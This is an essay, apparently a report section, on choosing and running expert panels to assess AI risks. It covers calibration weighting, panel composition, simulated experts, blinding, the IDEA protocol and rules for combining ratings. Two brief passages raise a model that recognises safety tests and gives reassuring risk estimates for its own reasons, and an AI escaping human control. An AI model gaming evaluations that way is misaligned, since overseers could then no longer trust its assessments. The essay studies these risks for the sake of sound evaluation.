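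Forum AI is right that two partisans are no substitute for one impartial judge, but dispassionate people can share a mistaken assumption too. Counting the viewpoints on a panel is a crude protection against that, though it doesn't rely on the organiser's opinion of who is fair-minded.

### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's *classical model* weights experts by how well they do on a test (Hanea and Nane, 2021, *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*). Besides the questions that matter, each expert answers *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible values into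 four intervals, and over many questions the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The *calibration score* measures how far an expert's results depart from those percentages. For *M* seed questions, the analyst calculates:

*G* = 2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

*p* is the expected share of answers in an interval, *s* is the share that landed there, and the sum covers all four intervals. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *G* at least this large by chance. The analyst approximates this probability using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score close to 0 means the expert's ranges are unreliable.

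An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the *information score* rewards concentrated estimates:

*I* = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *r*)

In this formula, *r* is the interval's share of the full range of plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, estimates of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15, while the vaguer 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. In the invented example below, three experts answered ten seed questions, and the cutoff is 0.05. The last column shows each expert's estimate of the chance that a new model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

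| Expert | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 50% | 30% |
| Precise | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 50% | 10% |
| Overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.00 | 0 | 2% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but only four out of ten contained the truth, when nine should have. The simple average of the three estimates is 14%, while the weighted average is 20%.

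If every expert guesses too low on nearly every seed question, they will all score badly, so the test can reveal a shared bias. But experts don't get extra weight for making different mistakes from the rest of the panel. Two accurate experts who make identical mistakes can both get a high weight, while a slightly less accurate colleague whose errors would offset theirs gets little.

#### Does weighting help?

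Fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate on such tests, according to *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018).

The true answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so researchers test the weights on seed questions held back from the calculation. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times.

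Performance-weighted combinations had the advantage because their estimates were sharper. On the held-back questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. An organiser who mainly fears false confidence about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights. Performance weighting can also remove the benefit of a varied panel. In 12 of the 33 studies, the version that analysts use most often scored exactly the same as the best single expert.

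Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen, who first asked how the weights would do on new questions, held back one seed question at a time and found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

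Colson and Cooke reply that holding back one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester holds back one tail, the remaining tosses give the first expert four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for tails then drops to 32%, although the held-back toss was a tail. The example is sound, but Cooke invented the method he is defending, so independent confirmation would be stronger evidence.

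A short test also can't distinguish between good experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions. One happened to get four middle estimates exactly right and, because of how the method counts exact hits, received a calibration score of 0.39, while the other received 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against reading anything into such a gap, yet the formula would give the luckier expert roughly half the other's weight. They recommend at least 15 seed questions, more than the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested.

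#### Seed questions for risks without precedent

The best seed questions require predictions within the field itself that can soon be checked. AI safety has some questions like this, such as what a model will score on a test that nobody has run yet, or how many attacks will succeed in an upcoming red-teaming exercise. The question of when AI would match expert virologists would have been a good one, since the answer came within months.

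Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic AI risk against outcomes, because the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk.

An organiser can fall back on seed questions from a neighbouring subject. When experts judged the effects of a parasite newly found in one species of oyster, the seed questions concerned the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. For AI, the questions might concern past cyberattacks or laboratory accidents. Hanea and Nane call past data from a neighbouring subject a last resort, and they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Someone who predicts next month's test scores well may have no special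 insight into whether an AI system would escape human control.

Experts may be less reluctant to take such tests than organisers fear. Only one of the 124 people at Burgman and colleagues' workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers.

### When few people qualify

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that few people know both a dangerous field and AI, and every further requirement shrinks the pool. Suppose 60 people understand both virology and AI models. If half have no disqualifying tie to a developer, a third of those have security clearance, and half of those are free, five remain, which is too few to divide into strata. Testing candidates would shrink the pool further, because the specialists who help write the seed questions can't be tested on them.

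Governments mostly give security clearance to their own citizens, often people who have worked for them, so cleared experts may share a nationality, a former employer and a way of thinking about threats. Splitting the work can partly address this. A broad group can choose what to test and set the standard for passing before anyone sees the results, and cleared members can then apply that standard to the secret material. The broad group still has to trust the cleared members' account of what they saw.

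Independent experts are also scarce, because the people who know a system best have usually built it or tested it under contract. An organiser can still use their knowledge by letting them give evidence and answer questions without a vote. This limits their influence but doesn't remove it, because the way they explain test results still shapes the verdict.

When a kind of expert is scarce, organisers may also settle for a token member, who makes the panel look varied but does not affect its work. An example is a person harmed by a chatbot who joins after the engineers have written the rubric and only gets to tell their own story. The other members may also treat that story as the view of everyone with a similar experience. Both problems are less likely if organisers recruit two such members before anyone writes the rubric and give them a say in what counts as harm, though this leaves fewer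 seats for others.

### Can language models fill the empty seats?

A language model is cheap and always available, and it will answer as a virologist or a member of any social group when prompted. Whether it can replace a missing panel member depends on the task.

Models can apply a written rule fairly well. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of AI safety in South Asian languages, GPT-4o's labels agreed reasonably closely with those of bilingual human raters (kappa = 0.64). But because the raters' guidelines mirrored the model's instructions, this agreement shows that the model applied the definitions much as the raters did, not whether the definitions suited South Asian users.

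Predicting what a group of people thinks is harder. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann et al., 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict people's answers to questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A perfect prediction scored 100, and spreading the answers evenly across the options scored 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Predictions were particularly inaccurate for religious and ideological groups. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people largely agreed, but worsened them where people were divided. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and larger and more knowledgeable models scored higher, so today's would probably do better.

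Newer models have had mixed results too. *AltRA-Test* compared models with the people who rated 350 conversations for Google's DICES dataset. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, matched the whole pool well enough to pass. When models had to pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only the much smaller Gemma 3 12B did, and the other three all failed among Latino raters. The pool included only 22 Latino raters, so one unusual sample could explain all three failures. Even so, a model that matches a whole pool may misjudge a group within it.

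Telling a model to adopt a group's identity isn't a dependable way to add that group's perspective to a panel. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that this often failed for the groups it was meant to represent, and advises against using it in place of people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes the technique's earlier results as fragile and sensitive to how researchers set up the test.

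Models may also be least reliable where a panel most needs another opinion. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), models' ratings of empathy in medical answers differed most from the human average on the prompts where the human raters disagreed most. Part of that gap may be noise, because the average of a few ratings is imprecise when the raters disagree.

Using several models doesn't make a panel varied. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of models disagreed on the safety labels for 10 to 20% of the examples they judged. They also cite earlier work in which models disagreed with each other less than people did. Models trained on similar data may agree because they make the same mistakes.

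Jackson and colleagues report promising signs that simulated experts give coherent estimates of catastrophic risk, but nobody has established that those estimates are accurate. They also consider the method circular, because the system making the judgement is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A model that had learned to recognise safety tests might give reassuring estimates for its own reasons.

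Without a model, many panels would have only human outsiders to guess what a missing group would say. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) treats models and human outsiders alike as estimators of a group's answers. A model can suggest harms that nobody has listed, or pick out answers that the organiser should show to people from a particular group, but it shouldn't have a vote. If people are included for legitimacy, even a perfect simulation would fail, because the people it imitates would still have had no say.

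### Choosing eight people to judge a chatbot's answers to users in crisis

Suppose an organiser needs eight people to judge how a chatbot responds to users who are suicidal, psychotic or manic. The organiser decides to ask them whether each response could put the user in greater danger and whether it would help the user reach support they would accept. Each row of the table starts with a mistake the whole panel might make.

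| Possible shared mistake | Member who might catch it |
|---|---|
| Missing signs of immediate danger | Psychiatrist who works in an emergency department |
| Treating one school of therapy as the only standard | Psychologist from a different clinical tradition |
| Judging a text message as if it were a conversation in a clinic | Counsellor on a crisis line that works by text |
| Assuming that a suicidal person will accept a referral | Person who has been suicidal and avoided services |
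| Not noticing how an answer could feed a delusion | Person who has lived through psychosis or mania |
| Picturing every user as an adult | Counsellor who works with teenagers |
| Assuming that help is close and affordable | Health worker from an area with few services |
| Judging one answer without the conversation that led to it | Researcher who tests chatbots over long conversations |

The organiser lists about ten candidates for each seat and picks one at random. Clinicians can come from professional registers, and counsellors from several competing services. For the two seats that require lived experience, the organiser should approach patient groups that disagree, for example about compulsory treatment, as well as people who belong to no group.

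Members in different seats can still share traits that affect their judgement. For example, a call to the emergency services can bring the police, which is more dangerous for some ethnic groups than for others. The organiser could decide beforehand to redraw the panel if all eight members come from groups with little to fear from the police, or if more than two trained or work at the same institution. If someone has a current tie to the developer or a competitor, the next name for that seat replaces them. The check for ties should include who funds crisis lines and patient groups, because an AI company may be a donor.

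Members should mainly answer questions that fit what they know. The psychiatrist can say how dangerous it is to mention a particular drug. Someone who has been suicidal can say what they would have done after reading the answer, which is more informative than their rating of its clinical risk. Everyone can vote on whether an answer offers acceptable support, but the report should show the clinicians' judgement of medical danger separately, so that five people without medical training can't outvote them.

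Seed questions can help with the factual part. A crisis line might share unpublished figures, such as how many of last month's users accepted a referral, and the organiser could see which members estimate them well. Those scores would justify giving a member more weight when the panel predicts how users will behave, but not when it judges whether a chatbot ought to keep listening or send the user elsewhere.

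The transcripts may distress any of the eight members, especially the two who have been through a crisis themselves. The organiser should offer support, let members stop without losing their fee, and pay everyone at the same rate. These terms also affect who agrees to serve.

If the organiser had money for a second panel, they could draw another eight people from the same lists and have both panels judge the same 50 answers. If the verdicts differed widely, the outcome would depend heavily on which individuals the lottery had picked. If the verdicts matched, both panels could still share a bias that came from the lists. For example, clinicians who believe that no chatbot should talk to a suicidal person may have turned down the invitation, and the organiser would learn that only from the record of refusals.

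## What reduces bias once the panel is at work?

Even a carefully chosen panel brings some bias to its work. The organiser can try to change the evaluators, usually through training, but changing the conditions in which they judge has worked better. Those conditions include what the evaluators see, when they learn each other's opinions, and how their ratings are combined into a verdict.

### Implicit-bias training

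Implicit-bias training tries to weaken people's automatic associations or make people aware of them. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants to see whether such associations can change. The studies covered topics from race to addiction, and most tested a single short session.

Scores on implicit tests changed, but often by less than 0.3 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.3, a randomly chosen participant would have a less biased score than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The true effects may be smaller, because checks for publication bias suggested that the reported effects were inflated.

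Behaviour hardly changed, and changes in test scores did not account for changes in behaviour. The second finding undermines the reasoning behind the training. If automatic associations caused biased behaviour, procedures that shifted the associations should have shifted the behaviour too. The meta-analysis can't rule out that one session is too short to change behaviour, because very few of the studies tried to measure change over time, as Forscher said in the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines the Link Between Unconscious Bias and Behavior*.

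Studies of professionals fill few of these gaps. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* covered 77 studies, of which only five measured what providers did and none measured what happened to patients. Seven were randomised trials, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour. Judges may instruct jurors to be fair and impartial, but *White Participants’ Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* reports that researchers have found similar appeals to egalitarian feelings ineffective even in the short term.

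A newer field experiment had better results. Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, tested a redesigned diversity training at a global telecommunications and engineering firm. The training led the firm to short-list more women and foreign applicants, and to hire more foreign applicants. Arslan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may fail because it takes place long before the relevant decisions and isn't specific to them. More diverse hiring isn't necessarily less biased, since nobody knows whom an unbiased process would have chosen. But the result suggests that a specific reminder just before evaluators open a set of answers is more likely to work than a general seminar months earlier.

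Changing the procedure seems to reduce bias more than trying to change people's attitudes. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (Merla, Gabbert and Scott, 2025) reviews 38 studies of decisions such as sentencing, hiring and medical treatment. Standard rubrics, decision protocols and changes to how people received information consistently did better than attempts to alter attitudes or awareness. The effective measures usually limited people's discretion or prompted them at the moment of judgement.

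Most of those studies used simulated decisions, and all concerned judgements about people, so the results apply best to evaluators who might judge a report by its author. A rubric can also have faults, such as the gap about disclaimers in the psychiatrists' rubric.

### Hiding who made the model

Blinding hides information that could sway a judgement. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested it in 2017 at a computer science conference that accepted about 16% of submissions. Four committee members reviewed each paper, but only two of them could see the authors' names and employers.

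The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were 1.63 times as high for reviewers who saw the authors' names as for blinded reviewers. The ratio was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a blinded reviewer had a 30% chance of recommending a top company's paper, a reviewer who saw the company's name would have a 47% chance. Reviewers who saw the names also bid to review 22% fewer papers and favoured those from top universities and companies.

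Reviewers bid for papers, so their preferences partly determined who read what. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh later showed that the type of statistical test used in the study can produce false positives under realistic conditions. A famous name may also indicate quality. But an outside safety assessment should not let a developer's reputation make up for weak evidence, so the result for top companies is a good reason to hide developers' names where possible.

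How much an organiser can hide depends on the material:

| Clue to the developer | How to hide it | What the panel loses |
|---|---|---|
| Name, logo or interface | Show every answer in the same plain window | Little, unless the interface affects safety |
| Model mentions its own name or maker | Replace both with a neutral label | Evidence on whether the model is honest about what it is |
| Headings, lists and other layout | Convert everything to plain text | Some of what makes an answer easy or hard to follow |
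| Tone, stock phrases and way of refusing | Have someone rewrite the answer | The tone itself, which can matter greatly to a user in distress |
| Policies, staff and past incidents in a safety case | Remove the passages | Much of the evidence |

Rewriting answers is therefore reasonable when a virologist checks whether instructions would work, but not when a counsellor judges how a chatbot treats someone who is suicidal. For the counsellor, it is better to keep the original style, mix answers from several developers in random order and accept that some evaluators will recognise which developer an answer came from.

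Blinding evaluators to a model's developer helps reduce bias even when some of them guess who it is. Suppose a famous developer's name raises scores by 0.5 points, and 60% of evaluators recognise its model's style. If a correct guess has the same effect as seeing the name, blinding reduces the average bias from 0.5 to 0.3 points. Wrong guesses could introduce a new bias towards whichever developer the evaluators have in mind.

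The organiser of a safety case review can control the order in which reviewers receive information. Some forensic laboratories use *sequential unmasking*, in which examiners record what they see in the evidence before they learn about the suspect. Reviewers of a safety case could likewise score the anonymised test results before they read about the company. They could change their scores afterwards but would have to explain why, so a reader could see how much the company's identity had mattered.

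### The IDEA protocol

Evaluators also influence each other. The IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, tries to let experts learn from one another without pushing them to agree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to use it to estimate how much AI would increase a risk such as cybercrime. The name stands for its four steps:

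1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads the same background material and answers alone, with written reasons. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. This format aims to reduce overconfidence.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the answers and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. The experts clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and question each other's reasons.
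3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second set of answers, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the protocol to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists approached took part. They estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that each stage of an attack would succeed and the damage done. They estimated each quantity for five hypothetical AI models of increasing ability, defined by the hardest hacking task that the model could reliably solve. Each person made about 50 estimates per round, spread over weeks or months.

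Some of the answers look like mistakes. The specialists knew the baseline for each quantity, its value when attackers have no useful help from AI. One specialist's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this specialist had ignored the baseline. The estimate could have been sincere, since bad advice from an AI might hinder an attacker, but a threefold drop is hard to explain that way. Another specialist gave the same answer for all five levels of ability, which could also have been a sincere opinion, since some quantities may not depend on AI at all. Because everyone had to write down numbers and reasons, the organisers could spot such answers and ask about them.

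One might expect people to be less certain, and so give wider ranges, when their estimates are far from everyone else's. The specialists also differed in how much they did this. The correlation between distance from the group's average and width of range varied from 0.08 for one specialist to 0.80 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation could be a sign of overconfidence, but it could also come from someone who knew something the others did not, so an organiser shouldn't use it to discount dissenters.

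#### How first estimates protect dissent

A written first estimate protects dissent because the expert records it before anyone can talk them out of it. People who speak late in a meeting have already heard what the others think and may adjust their view or keep quiet. With IDEA, the organisers know about every disagreement before the discussion starts and can ask the dissenter to explain.

Starting from someone else's number is riskier. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a risk model, then had a cybersecurity expert check all 12. They raised the chance that attackers could run their code on a victim's computers from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. They raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, which the expert called "a little high". They cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, which the expert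 clearly rejected.

Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works, but one expert's answers can't show how reliable such reviews are. That expert objected to all three changes after being warned that some of the numbers might be false, and the comment "a little high" could mean 85% as easily as 70%. It would be safer to ask reviewers for their own estimates before showing them the existing ones.

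#### How discussion can spread one view

Discussion can correct a misunderstanding. In a two-hour pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI's help. The baseline without AI was 25%. For an AI that could solve only a very easy task, one expert first answered 75% and then, after five minutes of discussion, 30%. The others had all said between 25% and 35%, so the 75% probably came from a misreading. The researchers excluded two experts' answers from the results because of misreadings.

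The pilot also shows how discussion can make a group more uniform without making it more accurate. The organisers divided the experts into two groups that worked separately, splitting up colleagues and putting people from the public and private sectors in each. The table shows their estimates for an AI whose hardest solvable task would take the fastest human team about four hours.

| Group | Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
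|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 55% | 60% |
| A | 3 | 40% | 55% |
| A | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 5 | 35% | 33% |
| B | 7 | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 20 points to 5 in Group A and from 3 points to 0 in Group B. Meanwhile, the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Anyone who saw only one group would have thought the experts largely agreed.

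Each group had settled on a different argument. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are tidy and isolated while real malware development is messy, so solving puzzles meant little. On the next task, an expert in Group B wrote that, because of the discussion, they should think more about whether the puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. An expert's estimate evidently depended partly on which discussion they had joined, although five people are too few to rule out chance, and Group B may have been right.

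The experts discussed each task before moving on to the next, so even the estimates they made before discussing later tasks were not independent of the group. The ransomware study avoided this because its specialists completed their whole first round before they met. An organiser with enough people could also keep two discussion groups separate, as the pilot did, and treat a large gap between their estimates as a warning.

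#### Keeping outliers in the final estimate

The ransomware study also preserved dissent when it combined the answers. A computer picked one specialist at random, calculated the total risk from that person's estimates alone, and repeated this many times, instead of averaging each quantity across the panel. Suppose eight specialists expect losses of $10 million a year and the ninth expects $100 million. The median is $10 million and the mean is $20 million, which none of them expects. This method gives a one-in-nine chance that losses will be $100 million. It would give a mistaken specialist the same weight, so it is more important to check odd answers first.

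Human specialists estimated only one of the study's nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five invented experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did, and some of their estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

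### Arbitration in STAR

Weidinger and colleagues used arbitration in STAR, their red-teaming study of a language model. Two annotators separately read each conversation and judged whether the model had broken a rule. They used a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their ratings. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a rating and an explanation. For attacks on a particular social group, this arbitrator also belonged to that group. The researchers kept all three ratings.

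Weidinger and colleagues report that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments. They often identified the precise point in dispute, such as whether a fictional story can promote hatred, or whether a model that accepts a hateful premise has endorsed it. Some of these disputes came from unclear instructions, so the arbitrators' explanations could help the organisers improve the rules as well as settle the case. Thoughtful explanations are encouraging, but they don't prove that arbitration leads to more accurate verdicts than a simple vote.

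The two-step threshold also misses some disagreements. If one annotator chooses "probably broken" and the other "probably not broken", they disagree about whether the model broke the rule but are only one step apart, so nobody arbitrates. An organiser who needs a yes-or-no answer should send those cases to an arbitrator too. When both annotators share a bias, they will agree and the arbitrator will never see the case. Sending a random sample of agreed cases to arbitrators whose background differs from the annotators' would give some protection.

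An arbitrator can also inherit a bias from the reasons they read, especially if one annotator writes more persuasively. To guard against this, they could record their own rating before reading anyone else's reasons, as in IDEA.

### How the combining rule can decide the verdict

Suppose three evaluators rate a chatbot's answer from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and the pass mark is 3. Their ratings are 4, 4 and 2.

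| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3 | Pass |
| Median | 4 | Pass |
| Majority vote | Two of three at or above 3 | Pass |
| Weighted mean, with 60% of the weight on the dissenter | 2.8 | Fail |
| Any rating of 2 or less blocks | One serious objection | Fail |

The evaluators' ratings are the same in every row, and only the rule for combining them changes. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can therefore choose the verdict, so the organiser should fix the rule before the ratings are collected. Cooke's system could produce the weighted row, for example, if the dissenter had done much better than the others on the test questions.

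Each rule for combining ratings amplifies a different kind of bias. Under the mean, evaluators can sway the result by exaggerating. Ratings of 4, 3 and 2 average 3, which just passes, but the strictest evaluator can make the answer fail by giving a 1 instead of a 2. The median is 3 in both cases, so it resists exaggeration, but it also doesn't reflect how serious a minority thinks a danger is. A blocking rule lets the strictest evaluator decide every borderline case.

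Letting any one evaluator block an answer works best when each evaluator is likely to miss a danger. Suppose each of three evaluators notices a particular kind of danger 40% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will catch 35% of the dangerous answers and wrongly fail 0.7% of the safe ones. A blocking rule will catch 78% of the dangerous answers but wrongly fail 14% of the safe ones. With ten evaluators, the blocking rule would wrongly fail 40% of the safe answers.

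If a missed danger could kill someone and a false alarm takes an hour to check, letting one objector block the decision is clearly better than putting it to a vote. For a large panel, the organiser could limit this power by requiring the objector to name a specific harm and having an arbitrator decide whether it is credible. This would keep a lone expert from being outvoted by people who had not noticed the problem, without giving a careless evaluator a veto.

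#### Jury learning

The rules in the table apply to a panel that has already been chosen. *Jury Learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues published in 2022, makes the choice of people part of the rule. The method needs a large set of past ratings from many raters, which it uses to train a machine learning model to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The user then specifies a jury, for example one in which half the members are women, and the system picks matching raters and combines their predicted ratings. The user can also see which jurors would dissent and how a different jury would decide.

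When practitioners built their own juries, they chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the system's classifications. This doesn't show that the new classifications were better. Suppose the dissenter in the invented example was the only clinician, and other clinicians would also have given a 2. A three-person jury with two clinicians would then have a median score of 2, and the answer would fail.

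Jury learning has the advantage of requiring someone to state whose judgement counts, whereas in a majority vote this depends on who happened to be recruited. However, a model only predicts the jurors' votes, and demographic traits predict an individual's ratings poorly. A panel of eight specialists judging a new kind of danger would also have far too little past data to train the model. Such a panel can still make explicit whose judgement counts by recalculating its verdict for several stated mixes of members.

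### One verdict or a record of disagreement?

Weidinger and colleagues argue that red teaming has to end in clear safety recommendations, though they acknowledge that some researchers want to preserve disagreement on subjective questions. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, and engineers need to know which answers to fix. A clear verdict also makes it easier to hold someone responsible, because if an assessment reports only that opinions varied, the developer can quote whichever opinion suits it.

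Preserving disagreement is most justified when the evaluators want different things. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores, for example, would hide a choice that somebody ought to make openly. Dissent is also worth keeping when the evaluators disagree about facts, because later evidence may prove the minority right. If the report recorded why one evaluator expected harm, investigators could check whether that harm occurred and whether the panel had reason to foresee it.

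An assessment can reach a verdict and still record disagreement, as courts do when they issue a binding judgment alongside a dissenting opinion. If three evaluators of a chatbot give ratings of 4, 4 and 2, the report could give the verdict, the rule that produced it, all three ratings and the dissenter's reasons. It should also say whether the dissenter disputed a fact or disagreed about what the chatbot should do. If they disagreed about what it should do, the report should name whoever decided between the competing aims.

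When a panel publishes its reasons, a detailed objection may explain how to misuse a model. The public version should then describe the danger only in general terms, and regulators should get the omitted details. On a panel of three, readers may also work out who dissented, even if no names are given. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the developer might therefore keep quiet, so the organiser should let members choose whether to be identified and should collect the first ratings before the developer can learn who gave them.
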